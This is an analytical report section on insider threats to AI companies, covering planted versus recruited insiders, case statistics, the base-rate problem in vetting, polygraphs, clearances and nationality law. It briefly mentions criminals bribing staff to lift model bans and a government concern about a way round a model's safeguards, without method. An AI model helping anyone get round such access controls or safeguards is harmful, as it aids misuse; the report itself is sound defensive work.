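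The FBI's National Gang Intelligence Center reported in 2011 that gang members in at least 57 US jurisdictions had applied for or obtained jobs in courts, police forces or prisons. This is weak evidence that gangs planted them, because some may simply have wanted a steady job and the figure includes applicants who were not hired.

Luis Alarid, an American border inspector, comes closer to a documented plant. Within a few months of starting work, he was letting through vehicles that carried marijuana and illegal immigrants. The smugglers, who included several of his relatives, paid him about $200,000. He was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2009, and The New York Times reported that some investigators believed he had intended to work for smugglers all along. However, a relative could have recruited him after he was hired.

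A prosecutor usually has to prove only that an employee took the money, not when they decided to, so some planted employees have probably been recorded as recruited ones. IBTimes UK's *Bank Worker Accused of Moving Nearly $1M From Six Customers* (2026) describes a case that could be of either kind. A former employee of Ameris Bank in the United States is accused, but has not been convicted, of using six customers' details to move $931,500 into her alleged accomplices' accounts. If the allegations are true, she could have met the accomplices before or after the bank hired her.

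Gangs try to plant people in companies. Intel 471 found adverts from recruiters looking for people who would apply for a job at a chosen company and misuse their access once hired. The adverts don't show how many of these applicants get jobs.

Criminal groups seem to regularly plant people in jobs that are easy to get, but bribing existing employees seems much more common. Nobody has a reliable count of either practice.

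### When planting is worth the trouble

A gang can delay paying a bribe until the plan has worked. The Tesla plotters and the BBC recruiter both offered money that would come mostly out of the ransom. RAND's $1 million limit on a criminal group's budget therefore restricts bribery less than it appears to, because an offer of 25 per cent of the ransom costs the gang nothing if the company does not pay. A broker can also search for insiders for the gang, and some insiders advertise themselves.

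A criminal group that plants an employee has to wait a long time for any return. It also has to find someone it trusts who is qualified and has no record that would put off an employer. Someone who can get a well-paid job honestly may decide to keep it and cut ties with the group.

Planting makes more sense when a gang can use the same access many times. A call centre agent can supply new customer records every day, and a border inspector can let through one vehicle after another. These employers also hire many people, so a gang can easily replace a rejected applicant with another. Family ties, like those in the Alarid case, reduce the risk that a planted employee will change sides or talk.

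Planting also avoids the risk that an employee will report the offer, which is how the Tesla plot ended. But planting helps a gang only if its own people can get the job.

### What would differ at an AI company

Engineers with access to weights at an AI company are hard to bribe and hard to imitate. Many are highly paid. Xuechen Li, the engineer whom xAI accuses of taking files to OpenAI, had sold several million dollars' worth of xAI shares. For someone that wealthy, $1 million is little compensation for losing a career and possibly spending years in prison. A share of the ransom could be worth more, but only if the company paid, and Coinbase refused to.

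High pay does not guarantee that employees will refuse to help criminals, since debts, resentment and threats affect well-paid people too. TrendAI describes cybersecurity professionals who were hired to help healthcare organisations against ransomware but secretly worked with the attackers.

Because few people have access, it is also harder for a gang to find a willing one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one employee in 1,000 would accept a bribe. A company with 5,000 support agents would have about five such people, and an advert might reach one of them. A team of 50 engineers would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. The gang would also have to work out who was on the team, and the BBC recruiter's mistake suggests that criminals do not always check carefully.

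Support staff at an AI company's suppliers are in much the same position as the agents in Indore. They may earn little, and some can see customers' accounts. A gang that bribed them would not normally gain access to weights, but it could obtain customers' conversations and use them for extortion.

Recruiting an employee at an AI company could also let criminals use a powerful model without stealing it. AI companies ban accounts that they catch misusing their models, and reserve some of their strongest models for approved customers. Some employees can lift a ban or approve a customer, and criminals already pay employees at social media companies to use this kind of power. For a gang that wants to use a model and has nowhere to sell the weights, such an employee would probably be a better and much cheaper target than an engineer.

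## Statistical studies of insider cases

Several research groups have collected dozens or hundreds of insider cases and counted their common features. These counts are the best evidence of how often employers hired someone who already intended to steal, and how often outsiders recruited an existing employee. They are less useful for estimating how many employees turn malicious each year, because the researchers counted offenders but not the honest staff around them.

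### Who collected the cases

Two of the collections come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Most were convicted, but it also includes people who defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors, if the evidence against them was clear. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) covers 83 people who took material from the Defense Department, whether or not they passed it on. All 83 were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by the end of 2017. Two researchers separately searched the public record of each case for 392 facts, and a third settled disagreements. Many of the same spies meet both studies' criteria, so the two collections are not independent evidence.

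Company cases come mainly from CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which gathers them from court documents, press releases and news reports. The institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft or other misuse. Most of the cases went through federal criminal courts, and the researchers left out any that were dismissed or settled.

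The cases in a smaller CERT sample more closely resemble the theft of an AI model. For an issue of the *Spotlight On* series, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) searched more than 700 cases and found 29 in which an insider used computers to steal intellectual property from an American organisation for someone abroad. They excluded thefts of classified government information.

The British government's adviser on protective security, then called CPNI, published an Insider Data Collection Study in 2013. It distinguished deliberate infiltration from later recruitment and from cases where employees acted on their own initiative. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* uses the agency's case collection to sort most computer misuse into five types: helping outsiders break into a network, taking sensitive information, improperly viewing or altering records, sabotage, and fraud. Either of the first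 two could contribute to the theft of model weights.

Academic studies are fewer. In *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics* (2016), Liang, Biros and Luse used software to analyse the text of 133 cases. They wrote that such research is rare because the data are hard to get.

### How many were planted

Two of the studies give a figure for planted insiders or a similar group. CPNI's 2013 study classed about 6 per cent of its cases as deliberate infiltration and 76 per cent as acts that the employees began themselves. Jaros and colleagues found that nine of the 83 thieves they studied (11 per cent) had sought a particular job or career in order to take material. Their category is wider than planting, since it includes people who refused a promotion to keep their access to secrets. But they had only public records, and for the other 74 they could say only that they found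 no evidence of such a plan. Even if the 83 were a random sample of all such thieves, which they are not, nine cases would be consistent with a true share of 6 to 19 per cent.

The table gives the shares for each kind of insider in the American collections. The Defense Department figures overlap because one person could have both sought the job and volunteered to spy.

| Collection | Sought the job in order to steal | Outsiders made the approach | Insider made the approach |
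|---|---|---|---|
| Jaros and colleagues, 83 people | 9 (11%) | 24 (29%) | 47 (57%) |
| Herbig, 66 spies who began after 1989 | Not counted | 27 (41%) | 39 (59%) |
| Collins and colleagues, 29 company thefts | Not counted | 6 (21%), with 12 unclear | 11 (38%) |
| Software Engineering Institute, about 1,100 people | Not counted | 157 (14%) | Not counted |

Outsiders recruited between one in seven and two in five of the known insiders, depending on the collection of cases. The share is lowest in the collection with the most ordinary fraud, which needs no outside help, and highest in espionage cases, where someone else always wants the information. An employee who steals a model to start a company resembles the fraud cases, while one who steals it for a state resembles the espionage cases.

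Not all recruiters are professionals. Of the 27 recruits who began spying after 1989, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends eight, and relatives three. Before 1980, intelligence services recruited 26 of 33. This fits the Taiwanese chip case, in which the alleged recruiter was a former colleague.

Herbig's division of spies into volunteers and recruits does not show who was planted, because people can be recruited either before they get the job, as the Cuban spy Ana Montes was, or after. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets in 1985 while he was still waiting for his security clearance. Nobody had placed him in the Air Force, but he already intended to spy before he had access to valuable information.

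Martin and Mercer also conclude from known case histories that most insiders turn after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common but "by no means unknown".

### Why planted insiders may be missing

Investigators catch volunteers more easily than planted insiders because a volunteer has to find a buyer and risks being caught in the process. Of the spies who began after 1989 and whose method is known, nearly a quarter started by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press has often reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to contact and tries to tap their phones. In the Defense Department cases, 28 of the 83 people dealt at some point with an undercover agent or informant. An insider planted by a foreign service already has a buyer and doesn't need to look for one.

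Planted insiders can also stay hidden for a long time. Montes was one of 11 people in the Defense Department collection who went more than ten years before arrest. Among insiders who work for states, the true share who were planted could be well above 11 per cent, but how far above is unknown.

For AI companies, the share of insiders who were planted also depends on who applies. The Defense Department asks about a recruit's foreign contacts and past before granting a clearance, which probably discourages some planted candidates. A company with lighter checks could attract more of them. Counting each of North Korea's remote workers as planted would raise the share a great deal, but most of them want a salary, and few of their cases were known when PERSEREC and CERT made these counts.

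### Motives

Money was the most common motive in the Defense Department collection, appearing in 40 of the 83 cases. Ideology followed with 25, then revenge and career ambition with 13 each. On average, each person had two motives. Jaros and colleagues thought the money motive came mostly from greed, because few of the thieves showed signs of financial trouble. A credit check would have missed many of them.

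Money was a motive for 28 per cent of spies who began after 1989, down from 45 per cent of those who began in the 1980s. Of the post-1989 group, 68 per cent received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 per cent. Of the 29 thefts from companies for foreign beneficiaries, 22 benefited an organisation or government in the insider's country of birth.

Collins and colleagues picked cases because the beneficiary was abroad, which partly explains the high share of foreign-born thieves. That share does not show that a foreign-born engineer is likely to steal, because the sample leaves out every foreign-born engineer who did not.

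Blackmail, or a perceived threat of it, played a part in only five of the 83 known cases. Opportunities for blackmail may be more common. A company that monitors almost 270,000 work computers, and supplied data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches, found that about 1 in 500 employees had used one to open extremist, violent or exploitative material. A blackmailer who knew about this could threaten to expose them.

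Studies differ on how often resentment is behind insider crime. The Software Engineering Institute found signs of resentment in only 51 insiders, or 4.6 per cent, and two-thirds of those committed sabotage. In the Defense Department cases, a setback at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to theft by 20 of the 83 people. The gap is partly due to what each team counted and partly to the mix of crimes. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* notes that revenge was the most frequently reported motive for insider attacks on critical infrastructure, unlike in banking. A thief who wants to sell weights or take them to a new job may show no grievance.

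### Timing and discovery

Age is a rough guide to how far into their careers people begin stealing. The average age at the start of the theft was 35 in the Defense Department collection, and half of the spies who began after 1989 were 40 or older. Most of the 29 company thieves stole shortly before resigning or taking another position, and 26 had planned the theft beforehand.

Jaros and colleagues measured the time from first theft to arrest in 79 cases. It was two years or less in 32 cases (41 per cent) and between two and ten years in another 36. These counts contradict their summary, which puts most cases at under two years.

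Long careers seem to be getting rarer among spies. Of those who began before 1980, 37 per cent lasted at least five years, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this trend heartening. Some of the decline is probably an illusion, since someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the best of the recent spies may still be working undetected.

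In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, colleagues noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those they reported it. A quarter of the thieves told somebody who was neither an accomplice nor a handler, usually a friend or a colleague. Both figures cover only people who were caught, and some may have been caught because they talked.

Luck also plays a part in catching insiders. In one of the CERT cases, a foreign company paid a senior engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years for his employer's trade secrets. The employer found out when it interviewed one of the foreign company's former workers for a job. Two other insiders were stopped at airports with one-way tickets.

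The methods insiders have used to steal material would not always work for model weights. Of the 45 Defense Department thieves whose methods are known, 24 carried material out in a bag or under their clothes, and ten memorised it, which would work only for algorithmic insights.

The company cases are more worrying for a company that relies on access permissions. Collins and colleagues knew what computer access the insider had in 21 cases. Eleven of these insiders had permission to see what they stole, six had an account but no permission for those files, and four had no authorised computer access at all. Those four bribed colleagues, stole passwords or tricked people into helping. An attacker may therefore succeed by recruiting someone outside the team that handles the weights.

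### Breach reports and cost surveys

The largest count of insider incidents includes both malicious and careless acts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between late 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate breaches. Insiders were involved in 12 per cent of the breaches.

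Mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, account for nearly 9 per cent of all breaches, and deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4 per cent, or 766 breaches. In 60 per cent of the misuse cases the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails work files to a personal account to use at home. Money was a motive in 33 per cent and espionage in 4 per cent. If those shares hold for all 766, about 30 breaches in the year involved an insider who was spying, and dishonest insiders of every kind caused one or two per cent of all breaches.

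Insiders may still be a serious threat to an AI company. Most criminals who break into networks want data they can use for extortion, and few of them need an employee's help because they can get it from thousands of badly defended firms. Someone who wants one particular file from one well-defended company cannot switch to an easier target, and so may have more reason to use an insider.

The annual changes are also unreliable. Misuse made up 8 per cent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 7 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2026, and Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in who supplies its data and what they can detect. A company that quietly dismisses a thief may never call in any of these organisations. According to Verizon, foreign agents are known to conduct espionage by posing as recruiters to get employees to talk, and an investigator may record such a case as an outside attack.

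The American government's definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so counts that follow it also include honest mistakes. If a survey reports a large number of "insider incidents", most of them may be mistakes.

Security companies also publish surveys of what breaches cost. Researchers typically ask staff at companies that have had a breach to estimate expenses such as investigation and lost business, then average the answers. In IBM's 2026 survey, reported in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the average for breaches of all kinds was $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. These surveys can't show how likely a breach is, because they leave out companies that had none. Their sponsors also often sell security products or services.

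### A yearly rate

Nobody has measured what share of employees become malicious insiders in a year. PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes insider research as having "no ground truth, innumerable variables, and sparse data". Calculating that share requires counting both the offenders and the people who could have offended, and CERT and Verizon have no count of the second group.

Of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 56 per cent held a security clearance at the time, which is about 38 people in 26 years, or 1.5 a year. Assuming about three million people held clearances in an average year, that is roughly one new known spy a year for every two million cleared people.

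This figure is a minimum. It counts only spies who were caught, and it leaves out people who stole for themselves. It also describes people whom the government had already vetted and who risked decades in prison. Few AI companies can vet staff as thoroughly, and their employees can take valuable knowledge to a legitimate new employer.

A second estimate uses cases at the AI companies themselves. In 2025 and 2026, xAI accused Xuechen Li of taking files, and prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan of recording meetings at OpenAI. Neither has been convicted, and both might be innocent. If the companies whose main business is building frontier models employ 20,000 people in total, which is an assumption, two cases in two years is a rate of one per 20,000 employees per year. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 165,000 to 1 in 5,500 per year.

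| Basis | Malicious insiders per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared Americans known to have spied | 1 in 2 million | Counts only those caught; assumed number of cleared people |
| The same, if investigators catch one in ten | 1 in 200,000 | The one in ten is invented |
| The same, if investigators catch one in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | The one in 100 is invented |
| Accusations at AI companies, 2025–26 | 1 in 20,000 | Two unproven cases and an assumed headcount |

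It seems reasonable to estimate that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 employees of an AI company deliberately steal confidential material each year. This range is a judgement, and its upper end allows for companies missing or hiding most of their cases. Most of the thieves would take documents or code, not model weights. Even at the upper end, almost everyone a screening test flags will be innocent.

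For a team of 50 engineers with access to the weights, the range means one malicious insider every 20 to 2,000 years. If a tenth of malicious insiders were planted, as in the Defense Department cases, the team would have one planted insider every 200 to 20,000 years.

These long intervals are averages over workplaces that mostly had no foreign intelligence service trying to place someone inside, so they are reassuring only for a company that nobody has targeted.

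## Vetting before hiring: what the tests show

The previous section estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 AI company employees steal confidential material each year. At those rates, even a check that rarely makes mistakes will flag many more innocent people than thieves. This matters less when checking a degree, which the university can confirm, than when judging what a candidate intends to do, which no institution records.

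### What a failed check means

The chance that a flagged person is guilty depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of people checked who are malicious. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of malicious people the check flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of honest people it flags. Out of everyone checked, a share *b* × *h* are malicious and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are honest and flagged. Therefore:

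share of flagged people who are guilty = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When malicious people are rare, this is close to *b* multiplied by *h*/*f*. If *h*/*f* is 10, a flagged person is about ten times as likely to be malicious as they seemed before the check. The check is useless when *h*/*f* is 1.

The best-known worked example is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science behind lie detectors written for the US government. The example assumes 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. An examiner can set the test either to catch most spies or to avoid flagging most honest employees.

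| Setting | Spies flagged | Honest staff flagged | Flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 1 in 201 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | About 1 in 20 |

In the sensitive setting, *b* is 0.001, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, and the formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5 per cent. The strict setting has a much better ratio of *h* to *f*, about 51 compared with 5, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing the strict test also lowers the chance that someone is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

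### Identity, interviews and past record

Identity and document checks catch people who use an invented or stolen identity. The practical evidence is stronger for these checks than for any other, since mismatched faces, ages and documents exposed several North Korean workers. They fail when a real person lends their identity, as the cleared defence worker John Allen Kurrle did, or when a planted insider applies under their own name, as the Cuban spy Ana Montes did.

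Interviewing a candidate in person makes it hard to use a stand-in or face-swapping software, because colleagues will expect the same person on the first day. However, it is a poor way to judge honesty. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which almost 25,000 people tried to tell lies from truth. On average they recognised 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. A lie was therefore only 1.2 times as likely as a true statement to be judged a lie, so an interviewer's feeling that someone is lying is almost worthless as evidence.

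Calls to former employers and universities catch invented careers, which many fraudulent applicants for remote jobs depend on. But most of the people in the technology court cases had real careers. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, had worked at Meta. A state can choose a candidate with a genuine degree and a good job history, who would pass these checks. References could reveal earlier thefts, but a company that settled quietly with a dishonest employee has little reason to tell the next employer.

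A criminal record check finds people whom the police have already caught. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) looked at 49 people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems in critical industries and found that 30 per cent had a previous arrest. *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23* (Brame, Turner and colleagues, 2012) estimated that about 30 per cent of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23. The two groups differ in age and background, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that saboteurs are about as likely as other people to have been arrested. Arrests are probably less common among AI engineers than in the general population, so a record might mean more in their case, but few candidates would have one. An American company may also have no reliable way to check records in a foreign candidate's home country.

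### Finances and foreign ties

Questions about money are meant to find people who would be easy to bribe, but few of the Defense Department thieves were in financial trouble. Unexplained wealth might be a better sign, but it usually appears after the theft has begun.

Questions about foreign ties address the threat of state espionage more directly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points to the US rules on military exports as a model. These rules allow some employers to screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with government agents, or business and financial ties. Such questions could uncover a second job, a share in a foreign company or a place in a state recruitment programme. A planted candidate may lie, but if the company later discovers the lie, it has clear grounds for dismissal without having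 to prove espionage.

Foreign background alone is a very weak signal. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. If a company with that mix flagged all of them, and every spy was among them, a flagged researcher would still be only about 1.4 times as likely to be a spy as one picked at random. The company would also miss people like Edward Snowden and Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, both of whom were born in the United States.

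### Polygraphs

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the recording whether the person was lying. But fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as lying. The National Research Council also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars are expected to, which matters in a workforce with many immigrants.

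The National Research Council's reviewers estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies, most of them of low quality. Their accuracy index is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The reviewers found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, but they thought the test was less accurate in real use. Most of the laboratory volunteers lied about mock crimes and had little to lose.

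All 57 studies tested people about a specific incident, such as whether they had taken a particular object. Screening is harder because the questions are general, for example whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who have made the same minor slip may understand that question differently and react differently to it. Screening applicants is harder still, because an employer wants to predict future conduct but can only ask about the past. The reviewers found no plausible theory linking, say, past drug use to later spying. They found only one field study of the accuracy of pre-employment tests, and it was flawed.

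A state could also train its candidate to beat the polygraph. The Council found reason for concern that people can learn to do this, and it had seen no evidence that examiners can reliably spot them. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Polygraphs may still deter some spies from applying, and people sometimes confess during them, but neither effect requires the machine to work. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real. It concluded that the test was not accurate enough for the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, to rely on in screening staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still set out options for Congress that ranged from expanding the programme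 to ending the screening of applicants and employees.

AI companies mostly cannot use polygraphs because a 1988 law bars most private employers from doing so. The law followed Senate testimony that about 400,000 workers a year were harmed by wrongly failing a polygraph, according to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). Congress exempted government agencies, which can also test some contractors' staff, so AI company employees are likely to be tested only as part of a government clearance.

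### Government security clearances

A security clearance is the most thorough vetting an American employee is likely to face. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against 13 guidelines, including those on foreign influence, financial problems and personal conduct.

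The main advantage of government vetting over a company's own checks is that the government can consult police and intelligence files. A government investigator might find out that a candidate has been meeting a known foreign intelligence officer, while a recruiter would not.

Nobody can say how many spies clearances have kept out, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to spy. Failures are easier to count. Five of the six well-known insiders listed by Pistillo and colleagues had access to classified information, and Montes was already working for Cuba when she went through her checks. The previous section estimated one new known spy a year for every two million cleared people. There is no group of uncleared people with similar access to compare that low rate with, and fear of prison may explain as much of it as vetting does.

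### An AI company with 4,000 staff

Suppose an AI company with 4,000 staff runs a full set of background checks that flags half of all malicious people and 5 per cent of honest ones. Nobody has measured either rate. The assumption is generous, because it makes malicious people 10 times as likely to be flagged as honest ones, twice the ratio for the Council's sensitive polygraph. For simplicity, the first two rows of the table use the yearly range from the previous section as the share of staff who are malicious on the day of the check. The 1 in 100 in the last row is invented.

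| Group checked | Malicious people in it | People flagged | Flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, top of the range | 4 | 202 | 1 in 101 |
| All staff, bottom of the range | 0.04 on average | 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 200 finalists for jobs near the weights, at a company a state has targeted | 2 | 11 | 1 in 11 |

In the first two rows, the company would have to investigate about 200 employees, nearly all of them innocent, and would still miss half of any malicious ones. In the last row, it would have to investigate only 11. The check is equally accurate in all three rows, but it is useful only when the company applies it to a small group that an attacker has reason to join.

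A second check can help to separate malicious people from honest ones. If a closer investigation cleared 99 per cent of the 200 honest people in the first row and confirmed 80 per cent of the malicious ones, about two honest people and 1.6 malicious ones would remain. This works only if the investigation uses new information. A second interviewer who flags a candidate because of the same foreign cousin will repeat the first one's mistake. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a better one, but the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It also found no serious research on combining several screening methods for security.

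This problem is smaller for factual checks. If a passport seems false or a university has no record of a student, the company can usually find out the truth within a day, so few honest people remain under suspicion. False identities are also much more common than spies among applicants for remote jobs. A company should therefore check everyone's identity and qualifications, but judge loyalty or vulnerability only for the few jobs that justify the risk of being wrong.

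### Employees who turn after hiring

Hiring checks can catch only planted insiders, because other malicious insiders form their plans after they are hired. If one malicious insider in ten is planted, roughly the share among known cases, and vetting catches half of those, it stops 5 per cent of all malicious insiders. The planted share could be higher at a company that a state has targeted.

Martin and Mercer say personnel security is meant to ensure that trusted people are trustworthy and remain so. To know that they remain so, the employer has to check them again. The US government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years and is now moving to continuous vetting, which uses regular computer searches of criminal, financial and other records to find changes. If something changes at a random moment, an employer that checks every five years will find it after two and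 a half years on average. Google's Linwei Ding founded his own company about a year after his first upload.

A yearly question about outside jobs and companies might have caught Ding, either through his answer or through a Chinese company register. It would probably not catch someone whose only change was a private conversation with a recruiter. Yearly checks would also wrongly flag some honest staff. If each check flagged 5 per cent of them at random, about 900 of the 4,000 employees would come under suspicion at least once in five years. If the errors were not random, fewer people would be flagged, but the same ones would face suspicion every year, probably because of where their families live.

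### How AI hiring differs

AI companies have been growing fast, and they can lose a candidate to a competitor if a check takes months. They could hire people first and vet them more thoroughly before giving them access to weights. This would also cover staff who move between teams, which a check at hiring would not. Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to each employee's access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government blacklists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would go through something close to the vetting for a government clearance.

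Leading AI research is a small field, so someone at the company has probably met a co-author or supervisor of any candidate with published papers. A criminal group would find it very hard to invent such a candidate. But a real researcher with a hidden obligation to a state would have the same papers and references. Infrastructure engineers and data-centre technicians, who may have more contact with the stored weights than researchers do, seldom publish, and their managers may know nothing about them beyond their CVs.

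Contractors and cloud providers' staff are the weakest point, because another company chooses and vets them. An AI company can write vetting standards into its contracts and audit the results, but it can't interview every technician in someone else's data centre. Stricter staffing is possible. Amazon runs separate data centres for American government work and says that only US citizens on US soil operate them. Doing the same for every data centre that holds a frontier model would be expensive and would select staff by citizenship, which is a poor guide to honesty.

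Some companies are hiring people with government experience. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach people, but they can no longer search government files on a candidate.

### Nationality, discrimination law and export controls

American law limits how far a private employer can act on nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids rejecting people because of their national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act stops most employers from favouring citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Both laws exempt jobs for which the federal government imposes a security or citizenship requirement. These exemptions don't cover a company that decides on its own that Chinese-born engineers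 are too risky.

Export controls, however, can require employers to consider a worker's immigration status. Under the US deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons. An employer can therefore let a Chinese engineer with a green card work on controlled technology without a licence, but may need one for a colleague on a work visa. An employer that confuses the two groups can break discrimination law while trying to obey export law. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, accusing it of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had said that export rules required it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in 2025, before any ruling on the merits.

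Other industries manage these duties with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Just Security argues that AI companies should adopt a modified version. Under an ordinary plan, a company records who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request, so an AI company would have to log what staff ask the model and what it answers. Each licence covers one employee, who can't do the controlled work while the application is pending. Some nationals of partner countries can work without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the policy is to refuse them all licences for military technology.

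In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order included foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. The company's understanding was that the government was concerned about a way of getting around the model's safeguards, which is unrelated to whether Anthropic's foreign staff were trustworthy.

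In California, where most leading AI companies are based, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. The argument for keeping the rules is that most flagged candidates will be innocent, and candidates who can read their reports can point out mistakes.

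### The China Initiative

The China Initiative is the clearest recent warning about nationality-based suspicion. The US Justice Department ran it from November 2018 to February 2022 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in the MIT Technology Review investigation *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, found 77 cases against about 150 people, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the time of the investigation, and many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial.

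Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in China and then pressed him for technical information. GE helped the FBI lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A jury convicted him in 2021, and he received 20 years in prison. Hiring checks would not have prevented this recruitment attempt, because the engineer already worked at GE.

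Other cases concerned scientists who had allegedly failed to declare Chinese connections on grant applications, and several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, after a jury had failed to agree. Four months later, prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the department ended the programme, Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but accepted that grouping the cases by country had made it seem that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

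The programme also frightened scientists who were never charged. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. An AI company whose vetting had a similar reputation could still lose more researchers than the number of spies it caught. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that someone who loses an American research grant over security concerns keeps the idea and has a reason to take it to a foreign government.

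### Should AI staff need government clearances?

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced technology, and said these could include help with vetting staff. Under such an arrangement, the government could keep its intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation, which might also ease the problem with California's disclosure law. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

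A proposal for compulsory vetting followed in December. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the US codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), is considering a rule that would require people in the AI industry to hold American clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. AI models had begun to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. It is unclear whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

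Supporters of clearances can argue that some knowledge is dangerous enough for the government to decide who has it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make that decision about code-breaking, though he called encryption a special case. A federal requirement would also give companies the legal exception they lack when they screen people by nationality on their own.

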